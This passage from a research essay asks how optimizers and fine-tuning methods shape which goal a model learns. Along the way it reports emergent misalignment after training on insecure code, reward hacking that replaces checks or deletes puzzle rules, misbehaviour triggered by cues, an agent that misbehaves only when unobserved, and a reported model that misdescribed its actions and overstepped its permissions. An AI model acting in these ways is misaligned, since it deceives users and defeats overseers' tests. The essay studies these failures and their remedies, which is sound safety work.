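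In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and trained on 10,000 images. They trained it a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly, and recorded its labels for 100 new images. They counted each pattern of 100 labels as one function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

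They couldn't sample random networks directly, because a random network almost never gets 10,000 images right. Instead they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two methods mostly found the same functions. For each method, a few dozen functions made up 90% of the results. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the random draws 1.61%. The common functions were also simple, in the sense that few of the test images lay close to the boundary between "odd" and "even". Mingard and colleagues got similar results with pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and with variants of SGD such as Adam.

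They attribute the match to huge differences in how many settings produce each function. If one function has billions of times as many settings as another, gradient descent will probably reach it first, whatever route it takes. If so, the match should be weaker when the differences are smaller, as they found after giving random labels to 20% of the training images. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the random draws, but only 24.3% of the trained networks.

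The optimizer's settings also made some difference when the labels were correct. With Adam and a different loss, the error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Mingard and colleagues treat such effects as secondary to the main question of why networks generalize at all, but these effects may matter more to a developer choosing between two goals. If a similar number of weight settings leads to each goal, the parameter-function map won't make either much more likely than the other, and details of the optimizer could determine which one the model learns.

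The experiment also counts two networks as the same function if they label the same 100 digits alike, even if they would treat an unusual image differently. So it can't show whether SGD and random draws would agree on inputs unlike the training data, where differences matter most for goals.

### Networks found by guessing

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used real guessing instead of a Gaussian process. Their program drew every weight of a network at random between −1 and 1, checked whether the network got all the training images right, and discarded it if not. The network had over 10,000 weights, and each task was to tell two kinds of image apart after 2 to 32 training examples. They had to keep the training sets this small because labelling 32 images by coin toss gets them all right about once in 4 billion tries.

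Chiang and colleagues showed that such a network could fit all the training images and still misclassify every one of 10,000 test images. But the guessed networks did well on the test images, much better than linear models. Guessed and SGD-trained networks with similar losses were about equally accurate. The researchers concluded that solutions that generalize well occupy more of the space of possible weights than solutions that generalize poorly, and that gradient descent isn't needed to find them.

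Two less extreme methods gave similar results on larger training sets. One adjusted a single weight at a time, and the other tried small random changes to the best network found so far. An earlier study, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained one image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods. The accuracies varied, but every method generalized far better than a linear model.

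The comparison at similar losses matters. Chiang warns in the slides that without it SGD would do much better, because most guessed networks have higher losses. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with how Chiang's team started SGD. The initial weights were drawn between −1 and 1, which is much larger than usual. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network labels the training images correctly. The slopes then almost vanish, and training practically stops.

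Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks of each kind, which learned from 16 examples to distinguish the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Starting weights | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Does not apply | 82.8% |
| SGD | Between −1 and 1, as in Chiang's experiment | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard, smaller scale | 96.3% |

Guessing gave much the same accuracy at every scale of weights tested, but SGD's accuracy improved a great deal. Scale made little difference to guessing because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change which label this kind of network picks. Starting SGD from the guessed networks also improved nearly all of them, although they already classified every training image correctly. So SGD has a bias of its own, and the solutions it finds are rare among the networks that fit the training data.

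They then changed the network's size. Making it wider helped SGD but made little difference to guessing, so they credit the improvement to the optimizer. With more layers, guessing did worse and SGD did the same or worse, which they attribute to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had at most 32 images.

Chiang's main finding holds in a weaker form. A coin toss would get 50% of the digits right, guessing gets about 83%, and properly started SGD gets 96%. The architecture, with a little data, accounts for much of the success, but guessing still makes more than four times as many mistakes as SGD. In all of these experiments, the researchers tested the networks on images like the training images, where only one answer was right, and didn't test which of two goals a network would pursue.

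### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

Some trial-and-error methods move in nearly the same direction as gradient descent. Suppose a program adds a small random change to all the weights at once and keeps it only if the loss falls. Every change it keeps points at least slightly downhill. The sideways parts of these changes are equally likely to go either way, so they cancel out over many changes. The average kept change therefore points straight downhill, which is the direction gradient descent takes.

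*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Stephen Whitelam and colleagues, 2021) proves that mutation and selection of a network's weights are equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added when the mutations are very small. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, has also argued that natural selection approximates gradient descent under certain conditions.

Natural selection often breaks those conditions. A large mutation can move a network or an animal across a barrier into a region that small downhill steps would never reach. The argument also assumes a fixed measure of fitness, but a gazelle's chances of survival depend on how fast cheetahs and other gazelles run, and those speeds evolve. In animals, only the genome mutates, so even if the equivalence were exact, selection would resemble gradient descent on genes, not on the brain.

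The noise from mutation matters most where the loss is flat. In the two-weight model with x1 = x2, gradient descent never changes the difference between the weights, while nearly every surviving mutation changes it a little. Mutation runs that start at (0, 0) will average out at (0.5, 0.5), but each ends at a different point on the line of perfect solutions. Smaller mutations reduce this scatter. A model's position on that line determines how much weight it gives to happiness and how much to the button, so two methods can be equivalent on average and still produce models that behave differently in the case the developer cares about.

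### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies are optimizers that turn this idea into a practical training method. In each round, the program makes several copies of a model and adds a different random change to all the weights of each copy. It scores the copies and then updates the original:

change in weights = α × average of (Z × ε)

Here ε is the random change made to a copy, Z measures how far that copy's reward was above or below the average for the round, and α is the step size. The update moves the model toward changes that did well and away from those that did badly. Evolution strategies alter every weight, as gradient descent does, but without calculating how any particular weight affects the reward, which is how gradient descent assigns credit.

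Until recently, researchers had used the method on networks with at most a few million weights, often with 10,000 or more copies per round. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 copies. This is surprising because each update then combines 30 random directions in a space with billions of dimensions. For a model with 7 billion weights and a smoothly changing reward, the update would be roughly 15,000 times as long as its component along the gradient. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may only need to change a language model in relatively few ways, but they leave the question open.

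They compared the method with two kinds of reinforcement learning, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All the methods used the same number of training evaluations.

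| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (better version) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, even though they used the same settings for every model and the reinforcement learning settings were tuned separately for each. The smallest Qwen model shows one reason the methods can differ. It almost never solved a problem at first, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successes to reward, but changing the weights at random sometimes produced a copy that did better.

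So computing gradients isn't always the better way to raise a reward, at least on this task. In a second experiment, which is closer to the question of goals, Qiu and colleagues tried to get short answers from Qwen2.5 7B by rewarding it for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", that answer was "Red". The reward depended only on length, so any three characters would have scored as well as "Red".

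Some of the models trained with GRPO learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The models trained with evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty, and they earned similar rewards. They also stayed closer to the original model. KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same text, was 0.27 for one version trained with evolution strategies and 1.59 for a GRPO version with a slightly higher reward.

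Here, with the same base model and reward, the choice of optimizer affected whether the model kept giving real answers. The evidence is limited to four runs per setting on one task. The methods also differed in how they explored. GRPO picks words partly at random, so it can produce a strange symbol and reinforce it, while the model copies in evolution strategies always chose their most likely word.

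Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation. Evolution strategies reward the average performance of many slightly different models, so a trick that works only with very precise weights won't score well. They haven't tested this directly. If they are right, the method would discourage fragile tricks, but not necessarily unintended goals. A model that reliably gets users to press a button might keep doing so after small changes to its weights. Developers using GRPO can also prevent the meaningless symbols by increasing the penalty, which changes the reward but not the optimizer.

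Razvan Pascanu and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that optimizers affect what kind of solution a network finds, as well as how fast, and that researchers should design optimizers with this in mind. The results of Peleg and Hein and of Qiu and colleagues support the first claim. But to choose a goal this way, a developer would have to know which optimizer favours which goal, and accuracy on digits or arithmetic doesn't show that.

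### Does simplicity favour the intended goal?

Pope and Belrose think the bias of neural networks works in developers' favour. In their 2023 essay, they argued that a society's values can't be very complicated, because almost everyone has to learn them and children manage it within a few years. Science can become much more complex, since no one person has to know all of it. Human writing is also full of moral judgments. For these reasons, they expect language models to act on human values before the models become dangerous.

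A critic can accept that human values are simple and still doubt the conclusion, because their simplicity matters only relative to the alternatives. Marks's pressed button may be just as simple a goal as happy humans. Children also learn early what gets them praised. As a rough guide, suppose that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the number of weight settings that lead to that goal. A goal whose description is ten bits shorter than its rival's then has 1,024 times as many settings, while goals with equally long descriptions have the same number. Neither side has measured these lengths.

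It isn't clear how anyone would measure description lengths, since they depend on the language used. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in a suitable language. They suggest asking how accessible something is to a learner that already has certain information. The text of *Hamlet* is very long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to identify it to someone who has memorized the play.

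This idea supports Pope and Belrose's argument in one respect. A network with random weights would need a long description of human happiness, whereas a model trained on human writing already has concepts that make the description short. But the same training also gives the model concepts of approval, flattery and passing a test, which shorten the descriptions of the rival goals.

Their claim about timing doesn't depend on values being simpler than every rival. Fine-tuning may not change a model that already pursues the right goal when it begins, just as the two-weight model that trained first on users without a button then stayed at (1, 0). Marks's remark that a model can't value the button until it knows the button exists is consistent with this, since the model could start learning to value human happiness earlier.

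The head start lasts only while the intended goal scores as well as the competing goal. Suppose the model is at (1, 0) and, in one-tenth of the new examples, an unhappy user presses the button but the developer's program still gives a target of 1. The only weights with zero loss are now (0, 1), so gradient descent eventually reaches them and the model ignores happiness, but the change is slow. With a step size of 0.1, it takes about 70 steps to get halfway, whereas the same model at first removed 40% of its error in a single step. A developer who stopped early would keep much of the original goal, but would need a way to tell when to stop.

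Experiments with two known candidate solutions have given mixed results. The CoinRun agent and the simulated mouse often learned the wrong goal, but they began without any knowledge of human aims. Mishra and colleagues trained language models on mathematics questions whose answer was always A. This is a better test of the claim about earlier training, because the models could already do mathematics. Some mostly kept solving the problems, as Pope and Belrose might have hoped, while others switched to answering A. However, solving a mathematics problem is very different from valuing someone's happiness, and "always answer A" was surely the simpler rule in that experiment.

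## How well does fine-tuning give language models a chosen character?

Mishra and colleagues' models learned a shortcut because the right answer in training was always A. Chatbot developers want to teach much broader traits, such as honesty or respect for a user's limits, but they also have to use a finite set of examples. Several recent experiments compare what the examples contained with how the models behaved in quite different conversations.

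### Insecure code and broad hostility

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes them praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty, such models got only 47.4% of the questions right.

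Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. Researchers usually measure it with eight open-ended questions from the original study, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They collect about 100 answers to each question and have another language model score them.

The original study also used two control data sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither made models broadly hostile in the original tests. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the insecure data had its strongest effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

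The teaching and insecure versions had the same target answers and differed only in their inputs. Training could change the same weights in both cases, yet a sentence about why the user wanted the code affected how the model later treated people in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the flawed code, whereas an assistant that adds flaws unasked seems malicious.

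The data determined the model's character, but nobody had chosen it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's group found the effect by accident. A developer who only wanted flawed programs for testing a security scanner could also have ended up with a hostile assistant.

### Why training finds the broad solution

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn to write flawed code without changing the rest of its behaviour. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that this usually doesn't happen because broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. An earlier report by the same group suggested that the broad solution may also be more stable.

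Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for narrow solutions, meaning ones that reach a similar or lower training loss while keeping the model better behaved in general. They found no strong runs that did both. This suggests that ordinary adjustments to the optimizer won't easily find narrow solutions, though it doesn't show that they are impossible.

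The two-weight model is one way to picture the preference, because its training relied most on the weight that affected the output most. A language model is trained on a lot of text about malicious characters. If a small change in its weights makes all its answers more like those characters' answers, gradient descent may find that change before it finds one that affects only code.

Researchers disagree about whether the model really takes on a malicious character. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that it picks up signs of bad intent in the data and moves away from its usual helpful manner. They also found emergent misalignment after training on strange but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those examples weren't cruel or dishonest, so the model can't have just copied bad behaviour from them.

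Li and colleagues think the idea of an evil character explains too little. They fine-tuned six models on harmful data sets, in 12 combinations of model and data set, and tested them on 822 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they had recorded each model's internal activity for every test prompt and measured its distance from the average activity for the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Models merely told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

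The figure probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the internal layer that worked best. But it shows that the misbehaviour has a pattern, and that a developer could partly predict where it will appear.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the data without changing its substance, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code and insecure code into conversations in which someone asks for advice. These changes cut the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise describes emergent misalignment as more brittle than earlier work implied, and suggests it may partly reflect the choice of data and tests.

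This brittleness means that a few bad examples don't always corrupt a model, but it also makes it harder for developers to choose a model's character. Training on advice and training on code can have quite different effects, even when both have the same content and express the same intention.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The insecure-code experiments used examples that researchers had prepared. In reinforcement learning, a model can also discover bad behaviour for itself through reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. For example, it might write a program that passes the one test it can see and fails on everything else.

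In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in the company's realistic training could also produce emergent misalignment. After later training on human feedback, the model still misbehaved in some contexts. Changing how the training prompts described the hacking worked much better. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this substantially reduced the broad misalignment, and Anthropic has used the method to train its production models.

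In a method called inoculation prompting, the developer uses the training prompts to tell the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, or that the behaviour is acceptable, and removes this instruction after training. The answers the model learns from can stay the same.

Telling a model to show a trait during fine-tuning can keep it from learning that trait. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on arithmetic solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

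The training data contained no English answers in capitals and no Spanish answers in ordinary letters, so no example showed one trait without the other. Two developers could still get different models from the same answers by using different training prompts. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results, though they depended on the test prompt. When trained with the instruction about Spanish, it wrote English in capitals 35% of the time if told only that it was a helpful assistant, and 75% if also told to be concise.

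The proposed explanation is that an instruction makes the behaviour more probable from the start, which leaves less for training to change. A language model learns by making the training answers more probable. If it is choosing between Spanish and English, training pushes it toward Spanish with a strength proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability it already gives to Spanish. The 1 − P term corresponds to the error in the earlier update formula.

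Suppose the model gives Spanish a 1% chance when the prompt doesn't mention a language and a 95% chance when the prompt asks for it. Training pushes the model toward Spanish with a strength of 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, which is about one-twentieth as strong. The instruction to use Spanish doesn't make capital letters more likely, so training still pushes the model toward them at full strength.

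Tan and colleagues tested this explanation with an invented association. They first trained a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they trained it on German answers. If those answers came with an ordinary prompt, the model started speaking German as Bob too, but if they came with "You are Alice", it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the "You are Alice" prompt did not stop the German from spreading, so it worked only because the model had learned that Alice speaks German. The effect was weaker in another version, where Alice wrote in capitals.

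### How well inoculation works

Tan and colleagues then tried the method on emergent misalignment. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three data sets: insecure code, reward hacking and strange tastes. In all three cases the models became much less hostile in ordinary tests but kept the narrow habit the examples taught. They scored about the same on general knowledge and reasoning as models fine-tuned without the instruction.

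These models could write insecure code without being broadly hostile in ordinary tests, which shows that a narrow solution was available all along. Adding a sentence to the data let Tan and colleagues find the solution that Zhang and colleagues couldn't find by changing the learning schedule.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model can learn a useful skill from flawed examples. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights entirely on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. The researchers think it learned to follow instructions and write proper code from these examples without adopting the cheating.

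Inoculation also worked well in three other settings. It made a model less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer in arithmetic, less abusive after training on hostile Reddit replies, and less reliant on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The wording of the instruction mattered, however. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

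If the proposed mechanism is right, prompts that produce more of the bad behaviour before training should prevent more of it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found this in four of five cases, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was the Qwen model trained on cheating programs. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, yet some were still very effective at preventing cheating afterwards. Perhaps these prompts made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear in the tests.

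Tan's group told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. A copy trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Adding an instruction to love owls during training prevented the increase. An instruction to hate owls also prevented it, but an instruction to love birds didn't, so the word "owl" apparently mattered more than the attitude.

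Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that inoculation usually requires the developer to know what might go wrong, since someone has to write an instruction that describes it. Tan's general warning about malice was an encouraging exception, because the same sentence worked on three quite different data sets. Both groups tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the evidence for reinforcement learning comes from elsewhere, including Anthropic's own training.

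### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues repeated several of these remedies and added details resembling the training data to the test questions. In the insecure-code tests, for example, they asked the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, although the questions had nothing to do with code.

| What the developer did | Model | Misaligned answers in ordinary tests | Misaligned answers with a cue |
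|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed 20% insecure code with 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed 20% insecure code with 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Trained on insecure code, then on 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the last case, the cue was a sentence about preparing materials for a class, so the teaching version was more harmful than the original tests had suggested, at least for one model. A cue of this kind affected GPT-4o much less, and it gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

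A cue in the prompt can affect whether a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The rest were safe and had no fish. Asked what to do when bored on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip. It had learned the training data's distinction between recipes with and without fish, but applied it to questions unrelated to recipes.

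Good examples can't remove this kind of behaviour if they never include the cue. If every fish recipe in the data is poisonous and every other recipe is safe, nothing in the data trains the model to write safe fish recipes. Adding a safe fish recipe would break this pattern, but a developer first has to realise that fish are the cue.

Inoculation can create a cue of its own, because the model may learn to misbehave when it sees the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on 90 innocuous answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner, and 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same answer format as the 90 examples. They then trained 10 models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without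 the instruction. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought back the Hitler persona. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. Dubiński and colleagues therefore don't treat the first result as typical.

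The problem was also smaller when GPT-4.1 learned from answers it had written itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Harmless prompts with similar wording no longer produced any misaligned answers.

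These remedies still help a lot, since most conversations don't contain the cue, and further training on good conversations left very little misbehaviour even when the cue was present. But it is hard to tell whether they have worked, because a developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have judged nearly all of these models safe.

### Documents about good conduct

Developers can also try to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour before training it on examples of that behaviour. In alignment midtraining, they continue the model's original training with a large collection of documents about how an AI should behave, then fine-tune it on conversations. They hope the model will act on the principles in situations that the examples don't cover.

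*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites encouraging results from earlier that year. Tice and colleagues used such documents to steer models' later behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues found that some of the effects lasted through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

To test how robust the effects are, Baines and colleagues invented a job with two possible goals. The model chooses one of five trading ships for a route. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter with seven rules, which often means paying more. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two goals led to the same choice.

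This is the same tie as in the example of happy users and pressed buttons, but here the developers had tried to break it beforehand. The table shows what the models did once the charter and profit conflicted.

| Goal in the documents | Later examples | Choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | Both goals always agreed | 90% |
| Follow the charter | 2% favoured profit | 13% |
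| Maximise profit | Both goals always agreed | 92% |
| Maximise profit | 2% favoured the charter | 46% |

When the later examples were ambiguous, the method clearly passed the test of control. When the researchers changed the goal in the documents, the model's choices in new situations changed to match. This is also good evidence for Pope and Belrose's view that earlier training can determine which goal a model learns when several fit the examples.

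But 164 examples that favoured the other goal, 2% of the total, were enough to undo most of the effect. The first stage of training could change every weight and used 190 million tokens of documents about the chosen goal. The 164 examples were more decisive, and they outweighed those documents even though the second stage used LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen.

Training likewise moved the two-weight model away from (1, 0) once some examples rewarded the button alone. A developer whose documents taught the wrong goal could correct it with a small set like the 164 examples, but a few careless labels could also spoil a goal that had taken much training to establish.

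Talking to the charter-trained model that now mostly chose profit wouldn't have revealed the change. Its answers still showed knowledge of the rules, and they stated a preference for the rules over profit about as often as before. The model also followed the charter less as doing so became more expensive, and this effect of price was stronger than before.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the later examples left out. All seven rules appeared in the documents, but the examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced stories of models following the two rules with general descriptions of that behavior, so much of the benefit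 apparently came from demonstrations within the documents rather than explanations.

The effect also depended on the type of fine-tuning. With another Gemma model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter to narrow down the options and then chose profit anyway.

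Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining works well with thorough fine-tuning but doesn't make up for gaps or mistakes in it. They studied a fictional job and used a short version of the usual training, so AI companies may get better results with unpublished methods. A real model will also have been trained on far more text about honesty and kindness than about an invented shipping charter, which could make those values harder to remove.

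### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than the previous model. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

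Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within the permitted scope.

This trade-off fits the problem of goals that usually coincide. In most tasks, the user wants the assistant to keep going when it meets an obstacle. But when the obstacle is a missing permission, the assistant should stop and ask. If training rewards finished work but includes few missing-permission cases, or scores them inaccurately, it may strengthen persistence in both situations. This is only one possible explanation, because OpenAI hadn't established the cause when it cancelled the release.

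Commercial haste is another possible explanation for the failure. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and it launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. Gangwar (2026) calls this pace breakneck in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. With more time, OpenAI might have written better training examples, checked the rewards more carefully or caught the problem sooner. If so, the failure is better evidence of how OpenAI used its methods than of what those methods can achieve.

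The cancellation also counts partly in developers' favour. OpenAI tested for deception and overstepping, found them, and gave up a planned release because of the results. Such testing keeps some failures away from the public, though it doesn't let developers choose a model's character in advance. OpenAI has said that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

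OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model, look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If a new version stays within its permissions even in tasks unlike its training, that would suggest the problem came from the training examples and rewards, and that more time could fix it.

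## Can developers aim the updates, or correct a goal after testing?

If two developers run the ordinary update on the same examples and scores, they get the same model. But a developer who can see inside the network can also change the update. In the two-weight model, for example, a developer could choose between happiness and button presses, even on data where the two always coincide, by stopping training from changing one of the weights. If the weights start at (0, 0) and the developer freezes w2, gradient descent reaches (1, 0), and the model rates situations by happiness alone. Freezing w1 instead gives (0, 1), and the model rates them by button presses alone.

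This is the best case for Pope and Belrose's claim that white-box access gives developers control. Natural selection kept or discarded whole animals and couldn't control which synapses a particular experience would change. But the two-weight model is simple enough that we know in advance which weight goes with the button, and nobody has a list of what each weight does in a language model. Researchers have found several ways around this.

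### Choosing which weights learn from which data

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) changes backpropagation by multiplying the error signal on chosen connections by a number that depends on the training example. A multiplier of 0 blocks the signal, so the weights behind that connection learn nothing from that example, while a multiplier of 1 leaves the signal unchanged. The network still computes its output in the usual way. A developer can confine everything the network learns from one kind of data to one part of it, then delete that part after training.

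The experiment most relevant to goals used a small grid where an attempt ended when the agent reached either a diamond or a ghost. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but they could see which one it reached in only some attempts, and the agent could tell which squares they were able to check. When they penalised the visits to the ghost that they saw, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when they could check its square and to go to it when they couldn't and it was nearby. With gradient routing, observed visits to the diamond trained one module and observed visits to the ghost trained another, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. When they could check 5% of the squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking.

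Routing also affected data that nobody had labelled. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues sent what the model learned from the word "California" to a single position in its internal activity. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position. The researchers call this absorption. They think that once part of a network is useful for a topic, later examples on that topic tend to strengthen that part instead of building the same thing elsewhere.

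Later versions have been tested on larger models, but they mostly remove knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million words and word pieces of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard method of making a trained model forget. The model needed about 6% more computation to learn everything else equally well. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave models with up to 5 billion weights separate, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language.

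Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking. They froze a model's original weights and added two new sets, one to keep and one to throw away. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flagged attempts to cheat. Only the disposable weights learned from flagged attempts, while both sets learned from everything else. The monitor never changed the reward, so the model earned no extra reward by cheating in ways the monitor would miss.

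The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model had to return both a solution and a program for checking it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the first trick. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the check but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. With routing, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after they removed the disposable weights, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Updating both sets of weights on every attempt and then deleting one left cheating at about 22%, so the routing contributed to the drop.

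In this puzzle, the model seems never to have explored the undetected tricks because it was already earning its reward with the detected one, but that won't always happen. Ward and colleagues warn that routing can fail if what the disposable weights learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to the undetected kind. The useful skill can also end up in the disposable weights and be lost when those weights are removed. The researchers chose tasks in which penalties were known to backfire, and their monitors followed simple rules.

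Routing improves control by limiting which weights gradient descent can change. Gradient descent couldn't change Qwen's original weights, and after a flagged attempt it could change only some of the new ones. If it could have changed every weight after every attempt, the developer would have had no separate set of weights to discard.

### Removing a concept during training

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

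If h is the list of activations and v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the training program replaces h with

h − (h · v)v

Here h · v measures how far h extends along v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), removing the part along v leaves (3, 0). The later layers then compute the answer without the concept. Because the answer no longer depends on that part of h, the slope along v is zero, and strengthening the concept there does not lower the loss. If the concept spans several directions, the program removes all of them. After training, the developer stops removing the concept and runs the model normally.

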